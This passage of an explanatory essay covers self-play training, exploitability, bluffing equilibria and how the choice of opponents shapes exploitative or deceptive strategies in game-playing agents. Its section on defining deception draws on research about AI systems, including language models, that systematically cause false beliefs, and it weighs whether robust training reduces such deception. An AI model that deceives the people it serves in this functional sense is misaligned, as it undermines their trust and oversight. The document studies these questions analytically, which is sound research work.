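# How self-play, league training and population diversity shape exploitative and deceptive strategies

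## Games, best responses and what counts as deceptive play

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games.

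An agent trained through self-play learns from whatever its opponents do. If they all give up too easily, it will learn to pressure them, and that habit may make it lose badly to an opponent that doesn't give up. Researchers have therefore also trained agents against their own past versions, against agents whose only purpose is to find faults in others, and against populations of agents with different styles of play. The choice of training partners affects whether an agent learns tricks that work only on particular opponents, bluffs that work on anyone, or play that no opponent can beat. We can distinguish these outcomes using a little game theory and one small card game.

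### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The rule may involve chance, such as tossing a coin to choose between two moves. Both players see the whole board in Go, so it is a game of perfect information. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player holds cards the other cannot see.

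The first player's average payoff is u(π, σ) when it uses policy π and its opponent uses policy σ. A best response to σ is a policy π that maximizes u(π, σ). A pair of policies forms a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own policy.

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a player an average payoff of at least v*, the value of the game. This holds against any opponent, even one who has studied the full policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard result that v* is both the most the first player can secure against a worst-case opponent and the least to which the second player can hold the first.

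Rock-paper-scissors shows why such a policy often has to be random. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. A game with such a cycle is non-transitive, so its strategies can't be ranked from worst to best. The equilibrium is to play each move with probability 1/3, which gives an average payoff of zero against every opponent.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. For the first player it is

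exploitability(π) = v* − min over σ of u(π, σ),

that is, the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its own best response. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time. Someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4: paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the quantity in this way, for one player at a time. Other authors score a pair of policies together. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two players' possible gains from deviating, and Timbers and colleagues also report the sum, under the name NashConv. Figures from different papers can thus differ by a factor of two for no deeper reason than this.

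Calculating the minimum exactly means going through the entire game tree, which nobody can do for a game like no-limit Texas hold'em, with its roughly 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead held one agent's policy fixed, which left an ordinary learning problem, and trained a second agent that used search to beat it. The first agent's losses to the second are a lower bound on how much it can lose, because a better opponent might win more.

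The same researchers showed that ordinary match results can badly understate an agent's weaknesses. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, they played an agent trained with A2C, a common reinforcement learning method, against CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. The A2C agent lost 0.72 per game. An exact best response to the agent would have won about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats, and by this measure the agent was slightly worse than one that picked its moves uniformly at random. A near-equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent, so a match against one reveals only some of an agent's weaknesses.

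Timbers and colleagues concede that exploitability can give a strong program and a very weak one the same score. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is maximally exploitable, and so is a program that resigns on move one. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it succeeds.

### A bluffing game in full

Bluffing is acting as if one's hidden position were stronger or weaker than it is. The smallest game in which optimal play includes bluffing has one round of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call it Basic Endgame and study it as a model of the last betting round when only two players remain.

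Each player antes 1. The bettor then draws a hand that is strong or weak with equal chance, and only the bettor sees which. With a strong hand, the bettor always bets 1 more. With a weak hand, the bettor may bluff by betting 1, or check and lose the ante. If the bettor bets, the caller either folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet. After a call, the bettor wins 2 with a strong hand and loses 2 with a weak one.

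Let c be the frequency with which the caller calls. A bluff wins 1 when the caller folds and loses 2 when the caller calls, so on average it earns

(1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c.

Checking earns −1 and bluffing earns 1 − 3c, where c is the probability that the caller calls, so bluffing gains 2 − 3c over checking. The bettor should therefore bluff with every weak hand if c is below 2/3 and never bluff if it is above 2/3. Only at c = 2/3 is the bettor indifferent, and so willing to mix bluffing and checking.

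The caller's side works the same way. Let b be the probability that the bettor bluffs with a weak hand. By Bayes' rule, a bet comes from a strong hand with probability 1/(1 + b). Calling loses 2 in that case and wins 2 otherwise, for an average of −2(1 − b)/(1 + b), while folding loses 1. The two are equal when 2(1 − b) = 1 + b, which gives b = 1/3. The caller should always fold if b is lower and always call if it is higher.

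So in equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with a third of weak hands and the opponent calls two thirds of bets. The lecture slides *An example of a Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in mixed strategy* solve the same game, in which a professor bets against a student on kings and queens, and state that it has no other equilibrium.

Averaging over strong and weak hands, the bettor's expected payoff for any pair of frequencies is

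V(b, c) = ½(c + 2b − 3bc).

Putting b = 1/3 makes the terms in c cancel and leaves V = 1/3. The game is worth 1/3 of an ante per hand to the bettor, and a bettor who bluffs at the right rate collects exactly that whatever the caller does. The four extreme cases give the bettor these payoffs:

| | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 1 | 0 |

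Each row contains a zero. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller's best response is always to fold, and the bettor averages zero. If the bettor always bluffs, the best response is always to call, and the bettor again averages zero. Both policies give up the whole value of the game, so both have an exploitability of 1/3. Exploitability is 1/3 − b below the equilibrium bluffing rate and (3b − 1)/6 above it, so bluffing too rarely raises it twice as much as bluffing too often by the same amount. For the caller, always folding has an exploitability of 2/3, while always calling has one of only 1/6.

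Learning agents playing the game in the table can cycle indefinitely if each keeps switching to its best response to the other. If the bettor never bluffs, the opponent's best response is to fold. The bettor then does best by always bluffing, the opponent by calling, and the bettor by never bluffing again.

Bluffing is profitable because it increases what strong hands earn. At equilibrium, a bluff itself earns the bettor −1 on average, the same as checking, so scoring bluffs one at a time would miss their benefit. Because some bets are bluffs, the caller has to call two thirds of the time, and strong hands then earn 5/3 on average, compared with 1 if the caller always folded. That extra 2/3, on half of all hands, is the entire value of the game.

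Ferguson and Ferguson give the solution for other stakes. With an ante of A, a bet of B and a probability P of a strong hand, the caller should fold with frequency B/(2A + B), and the bettor should bluff with that frequency multiplied by P/(1 − P). Doubling the bet in the game above raises the equilibrium bluffing rate from a third to a half. If strong hands are common enough (at least three quarters of deals at the original stakes), the bettor should always bet and the caller should always fold. The correct bluffing rate depends on the game, so an agent that has learned the rate for one set of stakes has not learned it for another.

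### Tricks, bluffs that last, and unexploitable play

An agent trained as the bettor against a caller who always folds will learn to bluff with every weak hand and will earn 1 per hand, three times the value of the game. This strategy is exploitative because it profits from an opponent's mistake and stops being profitable once the opponent corrects it. If the caller switches to calling every bet, the same agent earns nothing.

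No opponent can exploit a bettor who bluffs a third of the time, even a caller who knows the policy exactly, has unlimited time to think and makes no errors. Being unexploitable is a property of a complete policy, not of any single move, and in this game the bettor's unexploitable policy includes bluffs. However, this policy doesn't take advantage of weak opponents. Against a caller who always folds, the equilibrium bettor still earns only 1/3 when it could earn 1.

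An observer cannot tell from one hand whether an agent has learned the exploitative or the equilibrium strategy, because both make the same bet with the same weak cards. The strategies differ in how often they make that bet and in whether that frequency still works against an opponent who tries to exploit it. A high score against training opponents is not enough to tell them apart either, because in this example the exploitative strategy scores higher.

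A feint, a visible move that draws the opponent's response away from the real plan, raises the same problem with moves in place of cards. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) analyses the best-known case, the Allied effort before D-Day to suggest a landing at Calais when the real target was Normandy. In the paper's simplest version, the attacker picks one of the two places and the defender guards one. The attacker may first send a message about where the attack will come, which doesn't itself affect the payoffs. Because the game is zero-sum, the message carries no information at equilibrium and the defender ignores it.

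A feint can work in two ways. In the first, the feint ties up resources and the defender observes it imperfectly. In a model by Hendricks and McAfee that Crawford summarizes, the attacker divides a fixed force between two possible targets, and the defender receives a noisy signal of the division. Every equilibrium involves some misrepresentation, and some of it succeeds when the attacker sends troops to the target it will not attack and the defender commits forces there. Like the bluff, such a feint benefits the attacker even against a perfect opponent.

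The other way is to face opponents who reason imperfectly. Crawford adds defenders who believe whatever message they receive, and others who always assume the reverse. A sophisticated attacker can then profit from a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, by sending whichever one fools the more common kind of defender. When sophisticated players become common enough on both sides, this profit disappears and average payoffs return to those of the standard analysis. Such a feint therefore counts as exploitative, although one that directly lowers the sender's payoff can be part of equilibrium play.

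Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that deception cannot occur at equilibrium when both players see everything. A trap in chess or Go works only if the opponent misreads the board, but a bluff in poker can work even against an opponent who misreads nothing, because the cards are hidden.

### What makes a strategy deceptive

Many researchers define deception by its function, which avoids any suggestion that a program wishes to mislead. Under this definition, behaviour is deceptive when it benefits a player because the opponent infers something false from it. The idea comes from the study of animal signals, where biologists faced the same problem of attributing intent. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt a 1986 account by Mitchell: a receiver registers a signal and acts in a way that would be appropriate if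 its normal meaning were true, the sender benefits, and that meaning is false. Kenton and colleagues, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), chose a functional definition because it lets an observer identify deception without ascribing intent to a system, something that is hard to do with present systems and may stay hard with later ones.

Any signal will occasionally mislead somebody, so the functional definition needs to exclude accidents. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), require that a system cause false beliefs systematically, as a way of bringing about some outcome other than the truth. A trained bluff easily meets this requirement. The agent bets with weak hands at a steady rate, and it does so because training rewarded the policy containing those bets.

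Not everyone accepts leaving intention out. The traditional view in philosophy is that to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) tries to keep that requirement while still looking only at behaviour. It uses a counterfactual test. Suppose a defender holds its ground when weak so that an attacker will think it strong and stay away. The defender intended to keep the attacker away if it would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak, were the attacker certain to stay away regardless. This is an attractive compromise, but it requires knowing what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. One can compute the answer for a small game, but for a large neural network one has to run the experiment and trust that the network treats it as the same game.

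A harder objection is that a bluff may not create a false belief. At the equilibrium of the bluffing game, a caller who sees a bet should believe that the hand is strong with probability 3/4, and over many hands three quarters of bets do come from strong hands. The caller's beliefs are as accurate as they could be without seeing the cards, so it is unclear who has been fooled.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, treat randomizing as mere unpredictability and classify equilibrium play as non-deceptive by definition. For them, a deceptive player behaves one way long enough to shape the opponent's expectations and then switches, like a pool shark who loses a few games before playing for money. They study opponents who choose whatever would have scored best against the player's past actions. In one of their games, a player who alternates between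 two actions wins roughly every second round against such an opponent, while the best policy the player could announce in advance earns nothing. Ettinger and Jehiel, in *Towards a theory of deception*, also tie deception to the opponent's mistaken inferences, and model players who know only how others behave on average across groups of situations.

Sobel takes the opposite view. He calls a message deceptive when another available message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth on that occasion. Before any bet, the caller gives a weak hand a probability of 1/2. A bluff lowers this to 1/4, whereas a check would have raised it to 1. Since the hand is in fact weak, the bluff is deceptive, even though the caller reasoned correctly and expected some bluffs. Sobel's definition of a bluff also requires that the player would have acted differently had the receiver been fully informed.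 This condition holds too, because nobody would bet a losing hand against someone who can see it.

Sobel's reading seems more useful for trained agents, because it applies to the single act and does not depend on the victim being a poor reasoner. But the choice of definition affects whether training counts as reducing deception. Training an agent until nobody can exploit it removes deception automatically if equilibrium play is honest by definition. If equilibrium bluffs count as deceptive, the same training brings the agent to a particular rate of deception, here a third of weak hands, and does not tend to lower it further. People who disagree about whether robust training makes agents less deceptive may only be disagreeing about this definition. Whether deception must harm the receiver is also disputed, but the dispute does not matter in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always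 the other's loss.

### Four ways to choose training opponents

Zhang and colleagues describe self-play algorithms using a common scheme, which consists of a set of policies and a rule that determines which of them each learner plays against. The simplest case is naive self-play, in which an agent plays only against its current self and nothing damps the cycles in strategy. There are four main ways to improve on it.

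- Regularized self-play keeps the current self as the opponent but adds a penalty that holds the policy random enough, or close enough to a reference policy, to damp the cycles.
- Training against all past opponents makes the agent answer its whole history, either by learning a best response to the average of past play (fictitious play) or by meeting past players more often the harder they are to beat (prioritized fictitious self-play).
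- League training sets the main agents against frozen copies from earlier in training and against exploiter agents, which train to beat particular agents or the whole league without having to be robust themselves.
- Population-based training runs many agents in parallel, usually copying and mutating the settings of the better ones, so that each agent meets a range of different styles.

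## The case for self-play with a stabilized learning rule

In naive self-play, one neural network plays both sides, so the learner always has an opponent about as strong as itself. Training repeats four steps.

1. The network plays a batch of games against itself, drawing each move at random from the probabilities in its policy.
2. The learning algorithm compares how things went after each move with what the network had predicted at that point.
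3. It makes moves that did better than predicted more likely, and moves that did worse less likely.
4. The updated network takes over both seats, and the old version disappears.

Algorithms that learn as in step 3 are called policy gradient methods. The best known, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

Naive self-play often fails badly in games with hidden information. Defenders of self-play argue that the learning rule in step 3 causes these failures, and that a small correction to it removes the need to look for other opponents.

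### How naive self-play runs in circles

The cycle of best responses in the bluffing game is the simplest example of the failure. Here is one full cycle, starting from a caller who always folds.

| Who has just adapted | Bettor with a weak hand | Caller facing a bet | Bettor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor | always bluffs | always folds | 1 |
| Caller | always bluffs | always calls | 0 |
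| Bettor | never bluffs | always calls | 1/2 |
| Caller | never bluffs | always folds | 0 |

After the last row, the cycle starts again. Each change improves the learner's result against its current opponent by half an ante or a whole ante per hand. But after a full cycle, neither player is less exploitable than before, even though a developer who tested each new version against the previous one would see steady progress.

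Learning in small steps does not cure this. Write x for the bluffing rate minus 1/3 and y for the calling rate minus 2/3, so that the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. The bettor's payoff rises with x at the rate −(3/2)y, and the caller's rises with y at the rate (3/2)x. If both players take a step of size s in the direction that helps them, then

new x² + new y² = (x² + y²)(1 + (9/4)s²).

The factor on the right is always above 1, so each step moves the pair further from equilibrium until one of the rates reaches 0 or 1. With s = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 62 steps. Smaller steps only slow the outward spiral.

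Self-play can also cycle between learning and abandoning feints. Suppose an attacker loses k by diverting forces to a feint and gains g whenever the defender moves to meet it. If the current copy responds with probability d, the feint's average payoff is d·g − k, which is positive only when d is above k/g. Training therefore rewards the feint while the copy responds often enough. Once the copy learns to stay put, the feint loses k every time and the learner drops it. But a defender that ignores threatening moves is open to a real attack in the same place. The learner finds that attack, the copy learns to respond again, and feinting becomes worthwhile again. Whether the finished agent feints therefore depends partly on when its developers stopped training.

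### Adding a pull toward randomness

For years, most researchers responded by changing the opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that repeatedly compute best responses have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, and may need many rounds. The alternative is to change the learning rule so that it pulls the policy back toward a more even mix of actions.

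One such pull comes from entropy, which measures how random a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over the available actions a. For two actions it is zero when the policy always picks the same one and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at fifty-fifty. An entropy bonus adds α·H(π) to the learner's objective, so that certainty costs something. A more general tool is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

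KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)),

which is zero when π equals a reference policy ρ and grows as the two separate. If ρ gives every action the same probability, penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, built a learning rule called magnetic mirror descent from two such penalties. At each decision the new policy is

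π(t+1) = the π that maximizes E[q(A)] − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π(t)).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of an action A drawn from π. The term with α pulls the policy toward the reference ρ, which they call the magnet. The term with η is a brake that keeps the new policy near the current one, and a larger η means a larger step. The maximization has an exact solution: the new policy is proportional to

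[π(t) · ρ^(αη) · e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)).

With two actions and a uniform magnet this reduces to simple arithmetic on log-odds, the logarithm of one action's probability divided by the other's. In the bluffing game, with b the bluffing rate and c the calling rate, the updates are

new log-odds of bluffing = [old log-odds + η(2 − 3c)] / (1 + αη),

new log-odds of calling = [old log-odds + η(3b − 1)/(1 + b)] / (1 + αη).

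The brackets add what bluffing currently gains over checking, or calling over folding. Dividing by 1 + αη then shrinks the log-odds slightly toward zero, which corresponds to fifty-fifty. If α is zero, the division does nothing and the players' strategies cycle again.

If α is positive and the steps are small enough, the two players settle where the incentive and the pull balance. At that point, the log-odds of bluffing are (2 − 3c)/α, and a matching expression gives the log-odds of calling. This point differs somewhat from the equilibrium of the original game.

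| Penalty α | Bluffing rate | Calling rate | Bettor's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.085 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.669 | 0.002 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The heavily penalized bettor bluffs too often because the penalty pulls it toward a 50/50 choice. Game theorists call the point where such players settle a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player maximizes its reward against the other minus a penalty for departing from random play. Sokota and colleagues proved that their rule approaches this equilibrium exponentially fast when α is above zero and the step size is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's incentives react to changes in the other's policy. They also note that without the penalty, ordinary gradient learning cycles or diverges at any positive step size. For sequential games, their proof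 requires representing whole strategies in a special form. The formulas above use a version that updates each decision separately, which suits neural networks but is supported by experiments rather than by the proof.

### Shrinking the penalty and the step size together

If the penalty is made smaller, the step size has to shrink too. In the bluffing game with α = 0.1, training converges with a step size of 0.5. If we cut α to 0.01 and keep that step size, the spiral returns because the penalty's pull is too weak to offset the overshoot of each update. The step size now has to be below about 0.06. Starting with such small values would be safe but very slow, so developers begin with a strong penalty and large steps, which quickly move the policy to a roughly sensible region, and then reduce both during training.

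The main theoretical weakness of this approach, as Holeček and Lisý (2026) state in *NashDreamer*, is that magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to the quantal response equilibrium. With a fixed penalty, its exploitability therefore never reaches zero, and the theorem does not cover a penalty that shrinks during training. Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, derive tight bounds on how far the regularized equilibrium can lie from a Nash equilibrium at each penalty strength. In the bluffing game, the bettor's exploitability falls roughly in proportion to α. These results are reassuring about where training would end up if it converged at every stage, but they don't show that a large network does converge.

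An older method, regularized Nash dynamics, has the stronger guarantee. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) introduced DeepNash, an agent that uses this method to learn Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. The method keeps the strength of the penalty fixed and changes the reference policy instead.

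Each round begins by changing the rewards. When a player takes action a, its payoff falls by λ·log(π(a)/ρ(a)), where π is the player's current policy, ρ is the current reference policy and λ is a fixed strength. The opponent receives the same amount, so the modified game is still zero-sum. The players then learn in this game until they reach its single resting point, which becomes the reference for the next round. They cannot cycle because a measure of their distance to the resting point falls throughout each round. The successive resting points converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

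Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if they match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. They started from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9% of the time, with λ = 0.2. The first round ended with one player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Using those strategies as the new reference and solving again gave about 47% and 39%, so the bad starting point had lost most of its influence by the second round.

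The neural version, DeepNash, sometimes made absurd moves because a network's output layer gives every legal move at least a little probability. Its developers had to remove the least likely moves during fine-tuning and filter out remaining mistakes during play. Even so, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website in April 2022, which placed it third on the site.

Later agents added a second, cruder stabilizer, which is to average the network's parameters over time. The training program keeps a running average, usually

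average(t) = 0.999 · average(t−1) + 0.001 · current parameters,

and the developers deploy the average instead of the latest network. With these weights it covers roughly the last thousand updates. In the bluffing game one can see why this might help: if the players circle the equilibrium, the average of their positions lies near the centre. Averaging the parameters of a neural network is not the same as averaging its behaviour, though, so that picture gives only an intuition.

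Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, compared the averaged network with the latest one in three large training runs. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand armies across a grid and see only the area around their own territory. The averaged network was weaker for the first few thousand updates. After that it was stronger at every test, by 65 Elo points on average (equivalent to winning about 59% of games) and by 32 points near the end. The researchers suggest that the average may retain some of the earlier versions' ability to handle opponents that the current network no longer meets.

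### Evidence from games with exact exploitability

It is hard to judge from matches whether any of this produces unexploitable play, and researchers had computed exact exploitability mostly for tiny games. Leduc poker, a common choice, has 936 information states (distinguishable situations in which a player may have to act). Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite edges of the board) in which players cannot see each other's pieces.

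They then compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods playing against their current selves: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. Another was regularized Nash dynamics. The remaining three came from established game-theoretic families:

- NFSP, which trains against an average of past play
- PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses
- ESCHER, which minimizes regret, the difference between what a player earned and what it could have earned with hindsight

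Each algorithm got 50 settings per game, with three runs of ten million steps for each setting. The best five settings then got ten fresh runs each. The 7,000 total runs used over 345,000 processor-hours.

The three general-purpose methods had the lowest exploitability overall, at about the same level. NFSP and regularized Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three games and succeeded only occasionally in one version of Hex, while ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Games between the trained agents gave much the same ranking.

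I think the study's most telling result is that the best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set the default for PPO between 0 and 0.01. Earlier researchers who reported that PPO fails in such games may have run it with too little regularization. That would explain how a method with a reputation for failure could do so well without any new idea.

This result calls for caution because Rudolph and colleagues expected it and tuned the rival methods themselves, although they published all the runs. They tested only one member of each family, and PSRO alone has dozens of variants, though letting PSRO train each new policy up to 20 times longer did not help. Four of the five games resemble each other, and all methods still seemed to be improving at ten million steps. The researchers say they have not established that their hypothesis is true.

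Regularized self-play did better than its neural competitors, but its agents are still some way from unexploitable. In a check of their code, the researchers trained magnetic mirror descent for ten million steps and estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, an exploitability of 0.20 means that an ideal opponent wins 60% of games. Methods that store a separate strategy for every situation, without a neural network, get below 0.002 in both games.

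### Evidence from Stratego and Generals.io

The argument from scale begins with Ataraxos, a Stratego agent trained entirely by self-play (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It follows the recipe above closely. One network arranges the pieces and is trained with an entropy bonus. A second network moves them, and a KL penalty pulls it toward picking a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The bonus, the penalty and the second network's learning rate all shrink during training.

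The agent's performance depended heavily on how quickly the penalties shrank. It stayed weak when they shrank too slowly. When they shrank too fast, it improved quickly at first, but its play lost its randomness, it could learn little more, and it often became easy to exploit. The researchers also kept an averaged network, which was at least as strong as the latest one and varied less from run to run.

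Ataraxos also uses search during play. A third network predicts the hidden pieces, the agent plays out candidate moves against a copy of itself, and it then makes one more magnetic mirror descent update for that decision only. Search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218 Elo. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1733, well below the rating without search. The search had chosen moves that exploited quirks of the agent's own copy but failed against other opponents. Naive self-play has the same fault on a larger scale, and the same penalty prevents it in both cases.

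Sokota and colleagues tested the agent, Ataraxos, against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated Stratego player in history. They spread 20 games over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses and prepare between games. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship, it then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

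A second set of matches gives more evidence of what self-play contributes on its own. In Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer first played 50 games against the trained network without search and narrowly lost, 26 to 21 with 3 draws. He then played 50 more against the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way. Despite his experience from the first series, he lost by a wider margin, 31 to 14 with 5 draws.

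The training also cost less than $8,000, using 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, though this relies on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took. They also argue that DeepNash's record on Gravon overstates its strength, because the strongest players had mostly left the site and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced. This criticism comes from competitors, but it is specific. A direct match can't settle the question, because DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the DeepNash code no longer runs.

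The Generals.io agent is an even more direct test because it uses no search. Straka and colleagues trained PPO with an entropy bonus against the current network, without a league, past opponents or human games. The only reward was for winning or losing. Training remained stable even though they left out the KL term that would have turned the method into full magnetic mirror descent. They did need a curriculum that started the two players close together, since an untrained agent almost never finds a distant enemy base.

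The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played for two months on the public ranking ladder. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. Its records against the two strongest human players were 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the best earlier learning agent, losing one to a connection failure. That agent had learned from human games, extra rewards and a small population of training partners. Its developers had reported that without the extra rewards, self-play settled on an over-aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit.

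This comparison shows that a league is not necessary for superhuman play in a game with hidden information, long-range planning and plenty of room for bluffs and feints. It does not isolate the effect of the opponents, because the newer agent also had a different network and a far faster simulator. It is also unclear how sensitive the training method is to its schedules. Straka and colleagues tried three combinations of schedules, once each, and got similar strength from all of them, whereas Ataraxos depended heavily on getting the schedule right.

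### Is beating the best humans enough?

The main objection to this evidence is that a human who adapts is a weak substitute for a trained adversary. Niemeijer had 20 games to study Ataraxos. The agent trained on 163 million games, and an attacker given a hundredth as many could play over a million against a frozen copy. The attacker could also try lines of play that no sensible person would consider. Strong Go programs have lost to adversaries of this kind.

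It is also hard to tell from wins and losses where an agent might be weak. Good Stratego play involves a lot of randomness, so even a perfect agent would lose now and then, and a human who wins once can't easily tell whether he has found a flaw or been lucky. Either could explain the 67 games that the top Generals.io player won. Computing an agent's true exploitability would show whether it has a flaw to exploit, but Perolat and colleagues note that this is intractable in Stratego.

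Defenders of regularized self-play can reply that, in games small enough for researchers to calculate the worst case, the same family of learning rules is less exploitable than neural methods designed to approach equilibrium. It would be odd if the ranking reversed as soon as the game became too large to check. The matches are also some evidence that the agent is hard to exploit, because an expert with three weeks to prepare could easily beat a naive self-play agent stuck on one strategy in a cycle.

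I find this convincing as a comparison between training methods, but much less convincing as evidence that the large agents have no serious weaknesses. The convergence theorem assumes accurate values for every decision in the game, but a network trained by self-play gets accurate values only for situations that arise in its own games. Ten million steps cover a fair part of a game with a few million information states, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces, and even 163 million games cover almost none of them. In the rest, the agent relies on how its network generalizes, and the penalty on certainty does not correct mistakes there.

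Researchers could investigate this disagreement by freezing Ataraxos or the Generals.io agent and training a separate program to beat it, as Timbers and colleagues did in smaller games. Even a failed attack would be informative, and more so the more computation it used. The teams behind both agents have published their code.

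## The case for training against all past opponents

Regularized self-play damps the cycles by changing the learning rule. Fictitious play, an older method, changes the opponent instead. Each player can still switch completely to its best response, but it responds to the average of the other player's play so far rather than only its latest policy. George W. Brown proposed it around 1950 as a way to compute solutions to games.

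### Best responses to an average

Each round of fictitious play has two steps.

1. Each player finds a best response to the other player's average policy.
2. Each player adds the new policy to its own average:

average(k+1) = k/(k+1) · average(k) + 1/(k+1) · best response(k+1).

Every round has equal weight in the average, so the thousandth policy moves it by only a thousandth of the distance between them.

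In the bluffing game, each player's best response switches at the opponent's equilibrium rate, worked out earlier. The bettor always bluffs while the average calling rate is below 2/3, and the caller always calls while the average bluffing rate is above 1/3. The run below starts with a bettor who always bluffs and a caller who always folds. An indifferent player repeats its last choice.

| Round | Bettor's new policy | Caller's new policy | Average bluffing rate | Average calling rate | Exploitability of the bettor's average |
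|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always bluff | always fold | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.333 |
| 2 | always bluff | always call | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 3 | always bluff | always call | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.333 |
| 4 | always bluff | always call | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 5 | never bluff | always call | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.233 |
| 14 | never bluff | always fold | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.048 |
| 20 | always bluff | always fold | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.083 |
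| 24 | always bluff | always call | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.021 |
| 100 | never bluff | always call | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | never bluff | always call | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.013 |

The new policies go through the same cycle as in naive self-play, and they never become less extreme. Only the averages approach 1/3 and 2/3, oscillating around those values on the way.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. In the notation used earlier, with v* as the value of the game,

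min over σ of u(average π, σ) → v* and max over π of u(π, average σ) → v*

as the number of rounds grows. The exploitability of both averages therefore falls to zero. The two quantities also bracket v* in every round, so a developer who doesn't know the value of the game can still see how far there is to go. After 1,000 rounds of the bluffing game they are 0.3205 and 0.3405, on either side of the true 1/3.

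Robinson's proof is by induction on the size of the game. If some strategy is never a best response during a long stretch of rounds, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds. If every strategy is a best response at some point in the stretch, none can have fallen far behind the others in total payoff. The gap between the two bounds, added up over all rounds, is then at most a fixed number, which becomes negligible when divided by a growing number of rounds.

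The theorem applies only to the average policy, not the latest one. A developer who stopped the run above after 1,000 rounds and deployed the latest bettor would have an agent that never bluffs, with an exploitability of 1/3. The average bettor from the same run bluffs with 36% of weak hands and has an exploitability of 0.013. The simplest way to deploy the average policy is to keep every past policy and draw one at random before each game.

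### What a trick has to beat

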